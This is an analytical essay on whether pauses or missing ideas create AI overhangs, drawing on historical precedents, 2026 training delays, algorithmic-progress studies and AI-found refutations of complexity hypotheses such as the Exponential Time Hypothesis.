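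This looks like an overhang, since the most important component improved while nobody was using it for racing. But the record never quite returned to Heninger's trend line from the 1920s and 1930s, and then progress stopped again. Few people had much reason to spend money on very fast cars. Heninger suspects that with a more important technology, somebody would have fitted a jet engine sooner, making progress smoother.

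Alcohol is a possible precedent because the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved during the ban, so brewers and distillers might have sold much cheaper drinks once it ended. Heninger could not find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

Heninger gives several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and a year later strict guidelines replaced it. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field they expect to stay restricted. A ban reduces demand for the field's inputs too, so those may improve more slowly. Heninger concludes that after a temporary ban, AI would probably progress no faster than before, though a hardware overhang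 remains plausible enough to worry about.

The reasons are sensible, but several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of them contain no outside interruption that later ended. Those graphs could not have shown catch-up growth even if it usually follows such an interruption. Among the cases Heninger describes in detail, only land speed and alcohol had one. One of the two showed partial catch-up, and for the other there is too little data to tell.

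### Would AI be different?

The most important reply to Heninger came from a reader of the AI Impacts post, who argued that for many technologies the bottleneck is research into the technology itself. A ban stops that research, so no overhang builds up. AI may instead be limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper even if training large models is banned.

As a rough calculation, suppose a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years. After a five-year ban, developers with the same budget could train a model with 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as much computing as before. If the computing used in training runs had been growing fourfold a year, through bigger budgets as well as better chips, this increase would equal about 15 months of normal growth. AI would advance suddenly when the ban ended, but it would still be nearly four years behind where it would have been without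 a ban. This would not count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure.

The jump would be larger if companies kept buying chips during the ban to run the models they already had. If their stock of chips also grew fourfold a year, after five years they would have 4^5, or 1,024, times as much computing power, enough to make up all the lost growth in computing. So the size of the overhang depends largely on what the ban covers. Companies would still have a reason to buy chips if it covered only training, but a ban that made AI unprofitable would remove one of the chipmakers' main markets, as Heninger expects.

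Heninger's search provides much less evidence about overhang caused by an idea nobody has had, which needs different precedents. A ban can drive away investors and deprive makers of the other ingredients of customers. A missing idea does neither, so the ingredients go on improving for unrelated reasons, as aeroplanes did before 1919. But developers who come back from a ban already know what to do, while nobody can say when a missing idea will turn up.

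Heninger found a better precedent for the missing idea, but set it aside because its cause lay within the technology. Optical cables improved through a series of new designs, most of which needed one major change. The fourth generation needed three at once. It arrived later than the trend predicted, and capacity then grew unusually fast, as one would expect if several parts were unusable until the last was ready. But this growth only returned capacity to the old trend, and AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the figures for optical cables.

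### The training delays of 2026

AI companies have begun to interrupt their own work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer interruption in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his statement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

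In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing it down instead, which is much milder than the ban Heninger had in mind. Researchers at Anthropic and its competitors kept working.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay of a pretraining run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 94 per cent less than the delay to the run. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) briefly gives the main reason, that Anthropic delayed the run without stopping research and development. In the meantime, researchers can look for better methods, test them in smaller experiments, and use what they find in the January run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates how long dangerous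 capabilities would be postponed.

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write that an OpenAI proposal to limit how well models may predict text would miss, among other things, advances outside pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the six weeks on their later training anyway. If so, the announcement would describe a normal cycle more than an interruption.

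In the group's other estimates, measures that slow research itself have much larger effects, which supports this explanation. Amodei also proposed a waiting period before a company may use a new model to develop later ones, and Anthropic is trying one of 14 days. Lifland expects that a 14-day wait, applied to every model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Gould and Bostock think the effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly worse.

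Cutting researchers' computing power has the largest effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15 per cent cap on the computing used to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by about a year. Companies could still use the rest for customers and safety research. All these figures come from one group's models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The models also assume that research continues during the delay, so the figures don't test whether catch-up happens.

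Some people who design such rules assume there will be an overhang. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes requiring companies to test a model for a fixed period before using it internally, but letting them continue training in the meantime. One reason is that delaying training "results in an algorithmic overhang", in which better methods accumulate until somebody can use them in a large run.

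Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a company can lose six weeks of sales from a better model, and perhaps its lead, while dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. Lifland's figure of two to three days will be hard to check because nobody will see the model that Anthropic would have started in November. Evaluators with access to the company could at least record which methods were ready in November and which the January run added.

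## Whether neural networks could have worked earlier

The argument that a ban on AI would build up an overhang assumes that computing power limits AI more than ideas do. Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all of today's AI, offer a way to check this, because researchers published the early methods in enough detail for anyone to rerun them. Somebody with today's knowledge and a computer from 1990 could have matched results that took another twenty or thirty years if ideas were the limit, but would soon have got stuck if computing power was.

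A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable *weights*, adds up the results and passes a signal to the next layer. Training means adjusting the weights until the network's answers are good. *Backpropagation*, which became popular in 1986, works backwards from an error to find how much each weight contributed to it. *Convolutional networks* apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image. Kunihiko Fukushima anticipated them in 1980, and Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained them with backpropagation in 1989. The *transformer*, which Google researchers published in 2017, relates the words in a passage directly to one another and processes them all at once.

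The main ideas behind image recognition existed by 1989, but neural networks took over the field only after AlexNet won a competition 23 years later, in 2012. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs on two graphics chips, and nobody in 1989 had either. To tell whether these were necessary, we need to know how far a skilled team could have got without them.

### The digit reader of 1989

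In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network that LeCun's group had trained to read handwritten digits in postal codes. The original had 9,760 weights and took three days to train on 7,291 tiny images using a Sun workstation. It misclassified 102 of about 2,000 test digits. Karpathy could not find the original images, so he made similar ones from a later collection. His laptop trained the copy in 90 seconds, and the copy misclassified 82 test digits.

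He then added later methods one after another, and separately tried using more data:

| Version | Training images | Misread digits |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 7,291 | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error | 7,291 | 87 |
| Also a better rule for adjusting weights | 7,291 | 72 |
| Also images shifted by up to a pixel | 7,291 | 43 |
| Also dropout and simpler units | 7,291 | 32 |
| Copy of the 1989 network, more data | 50,000 | 54 |
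| All the later methods, more data | 50,000 | 24 |

Later ideas alone cut the mistakes from 82 to 32, or by about 60 per cent. The training would have taken nearly twelve days instead of three, which a laboratory in 1989 could have managed. One of these ideas, *dropout*, switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. It takes only a few lines of code but dates from 2012, so it seems to have arrived more than twenty years late. Karpathy checked every change against the same test digits, which makes the later methods look slightly better than they are, but the improvement is too large to be luck.

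The extra data would have been harder to use in 1989 than the table suggests. Labelling it would have cost money, and training on it would have taken about three months on the Sun workstation. Karpathy made 100 passes through the 50,000 images, or 5 million presentations, which is about thirty times the 167,693 in the original run.

Karpathy soon ran out of improvements that needed little extra computing power. A miniature transformer of about the same size did worse than the convolutional network, and many other inventions of the past 33 years only help much larger networks. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

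The 1989 network needed about 64,000 multiplications and additions to read one digit, and training takes about three times as much work per image. The whole three-day training run therefore took roughly 6 × 10^10 operations, or 250,000 a second. At that speed, a run of 10^18 operations, which is tiny by current standards, would have taken more than 120,000 years. A Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time, would have needed about twelve years. Researchers could have used the overlooked ideas to build a better digit reader in 1989, but they didn't have the computing power for anything like modern AI.

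### Beating Kasparov on a home computer

New ideas made a bigger difference in chess. IBM's Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on LessWrong, describes an attempt to find the earliest ordinary computer on which a modern program could have done the same.

The experimenter used Stockfish 8, a conventional program that searches through possible moves and has no neural network. To imitate a slower machine, the experimenter limited the number of positions it could examine. After 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and older programs, the experimenter estimated that Stockfish running on a 486 computer from 1994 would play at Kasparov's level.

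A year later, the same experimenter's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* used measured chess speeds for old processors instead of general speed ratings. This moved the date when a home computer could have reached Kasparov's level to 1997. The chess programs people had at home reached that level only around 2006, so better ideas could have made up for about ten years of hardware progress.

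The true figure may be higher. In the second experiment, Stockfish needed to examine roughly 80,000 positions a move to play as well as Kasparov. The post lists a 386 computer from 1989 at about 1,000 positions a second, or 180,000 at three minutes a move. On those numbers, the hardware was good enough eight years earlier than the post concludes. But a 386 had far less memory than the experiment allowed, so 1989 is only the earliest plausible date.

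But discovering a program takes much more computing power than running it. Stockfish's developers test each change by playing thousands of very fast games. A four-core computer from 2020 examined about 7.8 million positions a second, compared with 6,200 for a Pentium from 1995, so a test that takes an hour on the newer machine would have taken 52 days on the Pentium. A programmer in 1995 could have used Stockfish's rules but would have struggled to find them.

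Neural networks also suit old machines less well. On a 1990s Pentium, Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, needs about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach the same strength, and older machines may not be able to run the larger networks. That figure leaves out training, which takes far more computing than playing.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Researchers have tried to measure the value of ideas directly in language models, which learn to predict text. They compare how much computing an old and a new method need to reach the same accuracy. If the old method needs 100 units and the new one needs 20, the new method has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 5.

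In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted curves to the published results of about 230 models. They found that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy had halved roughly every eight months, a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. If all of that gain came from ideas that work on any machine, researchers in 2012 could have done far more with the computers they had.

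In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual improvements behind this figure and at first could not find them. They took a small transformer and removed its later refinements one at a time. Most refinements improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains implied that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older type of network, but the measured gain was only 7.9 times.

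That older type, the *LSTM*, dates from 1997 and reads a passage one word at a time while updating a memory. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. It rose from a factor of 7.9 to a factor of 29 in their experiments, and they estimated a factor of about 77 for the largest models of 2017.

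A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one, where C is the computing used in training and b is larger than a. To match the new method, the old one needs computing proportional to C^(b/a), so the gain is proportional to

C^(b/a − 1).

If a is 0.07 and b is 0.09, the gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. A method that is 8 times as efficient as the old one at 10^15 operations would then be about 800 times as efficient at 10^22, but in a run the size of LeCun's it would need about twice as much computing as the old method. These exponents are only illustrative, and images may scale differently from text, but Karpathy's failure with the miniature transformer is what one would expect.

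Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers made training 352 times as efficient at the computing levels of 2023. Better advice on how to divide computing between a larger model and more text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360 times. At 10^16 operations, the combined gain may be only 20 times, which is less than computer hardware improved over the same years.

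These totals are uncertain. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the figures for 2023 come from extending the curves to runs about 100,000 times as large. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only about a 7-fold gain, although Gundlach and colleagues quote a 60-fold gain from the same work. The broad pattern is more reliable, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the growing advantage directly.

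A researcher in 1997 could perhaps have written down the transformer architecture, but on the computers of the day it would have shown little or no benefit over the LSTM, and might have been worse. A useful transformer needed large-scale computing, just as a durable lamp needed a good vacuum. Any missed opportunity should therefore be dated from when that computing became affordable.

The advice on how to divide computing power between model size and training text is a good example of how short the remaining delay can be. OpenAI researchers published a rule in 2020 that favoured larger models over more text, and DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022. The mistake made almost no difference in small runs, and finding it required training many large models. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that researchers found the error fairly soon after it began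 to matter.

### Can such a method stay hidden?

Methods that work best at scale could still create an overhang. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that an idea that gives a 3x improvement today might give a 100x improvement if found years later, when training runs are much larger. The speed of Atlantic crossings jumped in a similar way in 1919, when aeroplanes that had been improving for years first made the trip.

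But the growing advantage also makes the method easier to notice. Forethought, a research organisation, imagines a world that had never discovered the transformer. By 2026 a good transformer would be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one would be perhaps 100 times as efficient, so a researcher who tried one could hardly miss the improvement. As computing grows, the potential jump gets bigger but is less likely to go unused. The largest overhangs should therefore involve methods that nobody tries at all, because even a clumsy trial would reveal such a large advantage.

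Forethought also thinks the paper may understate how much depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assigned a constant twofold gain to *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each word. Two other groups found that the gain grows with the amount of computing, although their estimates of its size conflict. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20.

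Much of what people call algorithmic progress may also be better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges this, calling the term a bit of a misnomer. To test the idea, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better designs a factor of 3.7.

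The two gains overlap, since together they came to a factor of about 15 instead of the 44 that multiplying them would give. Patel and Han also warn that small models benefit unusually from clean data, and that newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Their result still complicates the choice between ideas and computing as explanations. Most of the text collections they tested came from the same archive of web pages, so part of the improvement came from learning to sort text that people already had.

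Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing needed to match an earlier model's capability falls by a factor of about 20 in a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 200. Later developers can learn from the first developer's methods and even from its model's answers, so these figures don't show how quickly anyone could have reached the capability first.

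### A language model in 2002?

GPT-2, a model that OpenAI trained in 2019, could write a few fairly coherent paragraphs. Karpathy has since built nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight modern chips. The run costs $73, against about $43,000 for the original. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning methods (5), better use of the chips (2.5) and better data (8). The last three factors multiply to 100, so today's know-how might have produced GPT-2 with a hundredth of the computing.

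This lets us estimate the earliest plausible date. Each of the eight chips can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. If nanochat uses half of that, its run takes roughly 4 × 10^19 operations. Japan's Earth Simulator, the fastest computer in the world in 2002, could do about 3.6 × 10^13 a second and would have finished in about two weeks. Search engines had already collected more than two billion web pages by then, so there was enough text to train on. A team with today's methods and that machine could perhaps have built something like GPT-2 seventeen years early.

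A team in 2002 that didn't already know the methods would have had no realistic chance of building a model like GPT-2. Researchers found the methods by training thousands of models and comparing the results, and each full-sized trial would have taken the world's fastest computer in 2002 two weeks. As with Stockfish, computers could run the methods long before computing was cheap enough for researchers to discover them. The earliest realistic date for a model like GPT-2 is therefore probably within a year or two of 2019.

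Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one. In late 2024, EXO Labs ran a language model on a Pentium II computer with Windows 98 and 128 megabytes of memory. The model had only 260,000 weights and could produce simple children's stories at about 39 tokens a second. But it had been trained on modern hardware, and a model thousands of times larger ran far too slowly on the same computer to be useful. A home computer of the late 1990s could therefore have run a toy language model, but the demonstration is little evidence of whether anyone could have made a useful one at the time.

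### Gains from models that already existed

Once a model exists, new ways of using it need no large training run, so any delay in finding them is easier to attribute to a lack of ideas. The best-known example is *chain-of-thought prompting*, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In January 2022 Google researchers reported that including a few worked examples in the prompt raised the score of the company's largest language model from 18 to 57 per cent on school mathematics problems. A few months later, another group found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the question raised an OpenAI model's score from 18 to 79 per cent on a set of arithmetic problems.

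Chain-of-thought prompting needed only a keyboard and a suitable model. GPT-3, the first widely known model large enough to benefit, came out in mid-2020, and some of its users noticed the effect that summer. The first well-known paper on the technique appeared about a year and a half after GPT-3. The delay should not be counted from earlier language models because this idea also depended on scale. Google researchers found that the technique did not help small models and often made them worse.

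Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed other improvements of this kind in 2023, including letting a model use tools and choosing the best of several answers. They found that most raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The extra training usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run.

The next big step was to train models to reason at length by rewarding them for correct answers that a computer could check. OpenAI released the first prominent *reasoning model* in September 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the gain was equivalent to using about ten times the original training compute, although the models cost much more to run because they generate so much text before answering. By April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster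 progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

Researchers had been using rewards to train programs for decades before reasoning models arrived, but a model from 2019 would have produced almost nothing to reward. Forethought notes that a model learns from its successes only if it has some. In 64 attempts at a problem, a model that solves it once in a thousand tries has a 6 per cent chance of at least one success, while one that solves it once in ten tries is almost certain to succeed.

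The delays in this part of AI therefore seem to be a few years at most. They still matter to anyone assessing a new model, because the best way to use it may not exist when it is released.

### Is there a simpler method that nobody has found?

All this evidence comes from methods that people did find. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks there is a far better one that nobody has found yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack, and that companies are compensating with huge amounts of computing and engineering.

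Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, has a fairly uniform structure repeated about 100 million times, and he thinks it works as one general learning method. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, which is small. Evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees separated, yet people with the same basic brain went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex does this, but they can't turn any of them into a program with similar abilities.

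Byrnes guesses that a program built on the same principles could learn to think as well as a person on something like one gaming graphics card. He expects it to need less than a thousandth of the computing used to train leading models in 2022. A thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^22 operations. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 could have done that many in under eight months, so if Byrnes is right, there has been a hardware overhang for about eighteen years.

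He also expects little warning. Once the method does anything impressive that language models can't, he thinks it will need at most about thirty person-years of further work to far surpass people, which might take two years or much less. He thinks this partly because researchers who understood the brain in outline could fill in the details from some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely see sudden advances that could have come many years earlier, but he cites Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as examples. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that mathematicians had not solved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that such a problem may still have a simple answer, because many proofs look simple only after somebody has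 worked hard to find them.

The low computing requirement makes the objection stronger. If a method needs only a graphics card, tens of thousands of people can test it, rather than just the few companies with data centres. Byrnes could reply that most of those people now work on language models, and that few people were looking for the right thing, as with the one-time pad. But he also says researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand how the brain learns, so inattention can't be the whole explanation.

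Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gives a better reply in the comments. He argues that even if a new method exists, people will first build a poor version of it, run it on a very large computer and combine it with language models. That version would be useful more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman program on a gaming card. He adds that a method with a simple core may still take a long time to develop. Someone could explain most of how a modern language model works in thirty pages, but it took many years of research to work out what those pages should contain.

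Another commenter points out that each small step in evolution has to be useful, so if the brain relies on twenty tricks, a program with five of them should already do something worthwhile. A third replies that engineers who copy a finished machine may not add the parts in the order in which they evolved. Steam engines developed gradually from cruder ones, but a copy of a modern engine may not run until the last part is in place.

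Byrnes later cited the history of language models as support. He estimates that, apart from the transformer, better learning methods have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He takes this to mean that researchers get close to the best version of a method quickly, so a new one would not need years of refinement. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues fit this fairly well, since a single design change accounts for most of the gain they found. But the gain from that change grew gradually, as companies built larger computers over several years. Byrnes expects his method to need so little computing that this would not slow it down, but that expectation can't be tested against the history of the transformer.

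Greenblatt gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than about 32 leading chips will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, ahead of everyone else. He gives about a 10 per cent chance to a less extreme surprise, a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress that happens before AI can fully automate its own research. Byrnes thinks the new method will probably take another 5 to 25 years to arrive. If Greenblatt is right, people will first see it working poorly and at great expense in a data centre.

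## What AI's mathematical results of 2026 show about overlooked ideas

The argument about a simpler route to AI is hard to settle because nobody can test a learning method that hasn't been found. Mathematics is a cleaner test of whether good ideas get overlooked. A proof needs no laboratory equipment, so a lack of equipment can't explain why one came late. When AI searches for new superconductors, somebody still has to make and cool each candidate. In October 2026, AI models settled several famous questions in theoretical computer science within a few weeks, and anyone can read the proofs to see how long the ideas in them have been known.

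### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The problem known as *3-SAT* can be described with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for a hundred switches. Better methods replace the 2 with a smaller number, and the record in August 2026 was about 1.307^n, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For a hundred switches, that is roughly 4 × 10^11 steps.

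In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm could reduce the base to 1. Their *Exponential Time Hypothesis* states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. A strong version adds that the base approaches 2 as each rule involves more switches. Researchers used the two hypotheses to argue that hundreds of other problems are hard, by showing that a fast solution to any of them would give a fast solution to 3-SAT.

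Both hypotheses are false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic posted its own soon afterwards. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the main part of the running time as

2^(C n log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually beats any method with a fixed base above 1. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.66 when n is 2^100.

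OpenAI's and Anthropic's algorithms are useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting of the variables unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables (switches) or clauses (rules). The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's algorithm in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, but estimated that even the improved version would need inputs with 2^(8.6 billion) variables to beat the best existing methods on general 3-SAT.

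Programmers have improved practical 3-SAT software by trial and error for decades, but they could not have come across the idea behind these algorithms that way, because no computer could ever run them fast enough to show their advantage. A clumsy early transformer, by contrast, would have performed visibly better on a large enough computer.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm counts solutions instead of looking for one. It represents the problem as a drawing with a node for each switch and each rule, and a line joining a rule to each switch it mentions. Each line is given a 0 or a 1. A way of filling in the lines scores 1 if all the lines at each switch agree and every rule is satisfied, and 0 otherwise, so the total score over all ways of filling them in is the number of solutions. Such a drawing is a *tensor network*, which *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential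 Deterministic Time* (2026) defines for OpenAI's version.

A program can work out the total in stages. It merges two nodes, sums over the lines between them, and stores the results in a table. The table has an entry for every way of filling in the lines that still lead out of the merged node, so it doubles with each such line. If every node is joined to every other, any order of merging eventually produces an enormous table.

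Anthropic's method gets round this by rewriting the sum. For example, four nodes might sit at the corners of a square, with lines along both diagonals. If the program merges either the top pair or the left pair, both diagonals still lead out of the merged node, and the table has to record the bits on both. But the condition that the two ends of each diagonal agree can be written exactly as half the sum of two terms. Merging the top pair in the first term, or the left pair in the second, halves the number of bits the table has to record for the diagonals. The program expands the whole sum into many such terms and merges the nodes in each term in whichever direction requires recording fewer bits.

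The method then repeats this step on the merged network. Each level squares the number of nodes the method can handle, which doubles the logarithm of that number. In the best version, each level also divides the exponent of the running time by √2. After L levels, the logarithm has grown by a factor of 2^L and the exponent has shrunk by the square root of that factor, 2^(L/2), which gives the √(log n).

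The identity is a form of the eight-square identity, which the Danish mathematician Carl Ferdinand Degen found around 1818. It is also the multiplication rule of the *octonions*, an eight-dimensional number system from the 1840s. By the 1970s, researchers were choosing good orders for sums like this one. The newest essential part may be a method for turning a formula with many rules into a manageable number of formulas with few rules each, which Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane developed in the late 1990s. If so, the hypothesis could have been disproved almost as soon as it was proposed, and the delay was about 27 years.

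According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. OpenAI's model reached its result independently at about the same time. No one has pointed to any new mathematics that would explain the timing, but AI models had just become good enough at research to join the search.

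### 3SUM and shortest paths

Two other hypotheses were disproved earlier in the month. *3SUM* is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. *All-pairs shortest paths* is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points on a map of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³. Theorists had conjectured that no algorithm could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. For 3SUM on a billion numbers, the new exponent saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, even ignoring the extra work that the method adds.

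Earlier researchers had shown how to translate both problems into the following one: given two large collections of sets and a list of pairs, find the pairs that have a member in common. If each set is written as a row of 0s and 1s, the overlap between two sets is the dot product of their rows, and a table of all the overlaps is a matrix product. A program could compute each listed pair separately, or compute the whole table quickly and ignore the entries for unlisted pairs. In the cases that matter, both methods take about n² steps.

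The new algorithm starts with a fast method for the whole table, which Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Coppersmith's method relies on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, use a small case of it that anyone can check by hand:

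Σ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂.

The sum runs over j = 1, 2 and 3, with p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂.

Used once, the identity takes seven multiplications to get a result that normally takes two. But the x's and y's can be any numbers, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that each of the six products in the sum helps to compute k different entries of the table. Only the subtracted product serves a single entry. Computing all the entries then takes an average of 1 + 6/k multiplications each, which is about 1.07 when k is 81. The saving grows when the program applies the identity repeatedly to blocks of a larger table, and part of it remains when only some entries are needed. However, preparing the inputs takes so much work that, with k at 81, their theorem covers only matrices with at least 2^486 rows.

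The algebra was 44 years old, but the translation from 3SUM dates from 2010 and the one from shortest paths from 2020. If those translations were missing parts, the delays were 16 and 6 years rather than 44. A good team in the 1980s might have found them too, but they are substantial theorems, so it seems fairer to count from the later dates.

The best evidence of an overlooked idea is a footnote on an earlier attempt by Alman and Vassilevska Williams to skip unwanted entries in this way. Their plan was right, but it failed with the identities they tried, which included a better-known one from 1990. Bednorz and Müller similarly spent two years on nickel oxides before they turned to copper. The approach fails for most fast multiplication methods, so somebody had to go back to an older one that later work had surpassed.

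### What a short proof is evidence of

Simpler proofs soon followed. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted an easier refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) within two days of OpenAI's announcement. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page refutation that they called "elementary and self-contained". Karingula and Lovett's version of the 3SUM result came nine days after the original.

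Everyone who wrote a simpler proof already knew that the hypothesis was false and which method had disproved it, so those proofs don't show that the answers were easy to find or that people simply failed to look. Bonneau and Miller had the same advantage when they redesigned Bitcoin. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing among countless possible identities and ways to use them, and a finished proof doesn't include the ones that would have failed.

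AI also helped produce the simpler proofs. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas were their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and approaches. Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications. The original proofs were also much harder to follow. Impagliazzo called the first version that OpenAI sent "completely unreadable", according to Xu Yue (2026) in China Science Daily, and outside experts helped rewrite it before publication.

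Even without AI, short proofs often follow long ones. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) gives the example of the PCP theorem, a landmark of the early 1990s whose original proof Fortnow gave up trying to fully understand. Irit Dinur found a much simpler one more than a decade later. Nobody takes this to mean that the theorem had been easy all along. But a short proof does rule out the explanation that a delay happened because the argument was too long for a person to hold in mind.

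### When everyone believes the answer is no

Belief in a hypothesis can delay its refutation. A theorist who thinks that 3-SAT must take exponential time will try to lower the base of the exponential from 1.308 to 1.307, or will use the hypothesis to prove other things. There is plenty of evidence that people believed such hypotheses. Beame (2024) told students in *CSE 599I Course Notes* that the 3-SAT hypothesis seemed a reasonable conjecture after more than fifty years of effort had barely improved on brute force. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), allowed that the strong version might be false but thought that nobody was likely to disprove it soon. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many people considered the set problem behind 3SUM one of the most reliably hard in the field.

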